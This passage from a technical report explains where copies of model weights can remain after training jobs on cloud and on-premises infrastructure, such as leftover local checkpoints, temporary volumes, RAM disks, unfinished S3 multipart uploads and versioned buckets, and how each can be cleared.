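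When a customer stops or terminates an Amazon machine, AWS destroys the encryption key for its built-in drives and resets every block on them. This also removes data that deleting files leaves behind.

Local checkpoint files can also be deleted while the machine still exists. Kubeflow Trainer stores them in a temporary volume on the machine's drive, and Kubernetes deletes that volume when the pod terminates. But the NVIDIA Resiliency Extension leaves its last local checkpoint in place after a job ends.

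The temporary volume can hold much more than the finished checkpoint. In Red Hat's example of fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with a small set of added weights, the checkpoint is only 1.6 GB, but saving it takes 68 GB of temporary space. The final model is 67 GB, so the temporary files may well contain a copy of the whole model, which someone who looked only at the finished checkpoint would miss.

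The usual way to delete files automatically from remote storage is a lifecycle rule, which removes them from the bucket after a set time. Kubeflow Trainer limits the number of checkpoints only on the local volume, so everything it uploads to S3 stays there until a lifecycle rule or a person deletes it.

### Machines that still hold weights after a failure

A failed machine may keep its checkpoints after the run has moved to another machine. AWS's *Manually replace or reboot a node using Slurm* suggests that customers consider rebooting a HyperPod machine after a temporary problem, such as a system hang or a memory leak. The checkpoint files on its local drive survive the reboot. If the customer replaces and terminates the machine instead, its built-in drives become unreadable, but the customer depends on the provider to clear the machine's memory.

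A company that owns its machines can't rely on a cloud provider to remove the data. If a machine no longer starts, the operator may be unable to delete its files before sending it away for repair. With the NVIDIA Resiliency Extension and one replica, that machine's drive could hold an eighth of the reference run's weights. If the operator encrypted the drive beforehand and stored the key elsewhere, destroying the key would make the weights unreadable.

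When a job restarts under Google's service, the RAM disk may still have the previous job's configuration file and last checkpoint. The new job writes its own configuration and waits for the Replicator to restart and clean up before it looks for a checkpoint. This cleanup can't remove the latest checkpoint, because the job may need it to resume.

If the customer never restarts the job, someone has to delete the service's configuration to remove the RAM disks. That configuration applies to the whole cluster, so an operator would first have to check that no other job is using it.

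Turning off HyperPod's feature removes its memory daemon, according to AWS's *ClusterTieredStorageConfig*, but AWS doesn't specify what happens to the checkpoints the daemon was managing. Rebooting the machines afterward would clear any remaining checkpoints from memory.

### Unfinished uploads and old versions

Stopping a job can create another checkpoint. When Kubernetes signals a training pod to stop, Kubeflow Trainer saves the current state and uploads it to S3. Red Hat warns that the default shutdown period may be too short for a very large model, so the last checkpoint may be incomplete. An incomplete checkpoint can still contain usable parts of the weights.

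Object storage can make interrupted saves harder to clean up. NeMo AutoModel, NVIDIA's tool for training and fine-tuning models, normally marks an interrupted save and replaces the old folder automatically. But NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* says both functions require a local file system, so neither works when the tool writes directly to object storage.

An interrupted transfer can also leave data that doesn't appear in an ordinary list of files. Programs often upload large files to S3 in parts, which S3 joins at the end. If the program stops before then, the uploaded parts remain until someone or a lifecycle rule cancels the upload. If the reference run stopped halfway through a save, up to about 600 GB of these parts could remain. A rule that deletes finished checkpoints after a week would not remove them, so the bucket needs a separate rule for unfinished uploads.

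Deleted checkpoints may also remain if the bucket has versioning turned on, which keeps earlier versions of changed or deleted files. An ordinary deletion hides the file from the normal list, but an account with permission to read old versions can still retrieve it.

In the earlier count for Google's service, the bucket holds 336 backups if the customer deletes each one after a week. With versioning on and no rule to delete old versions, the normal list would still show 336, but the bucket would hold all 2,880 after 60 days.
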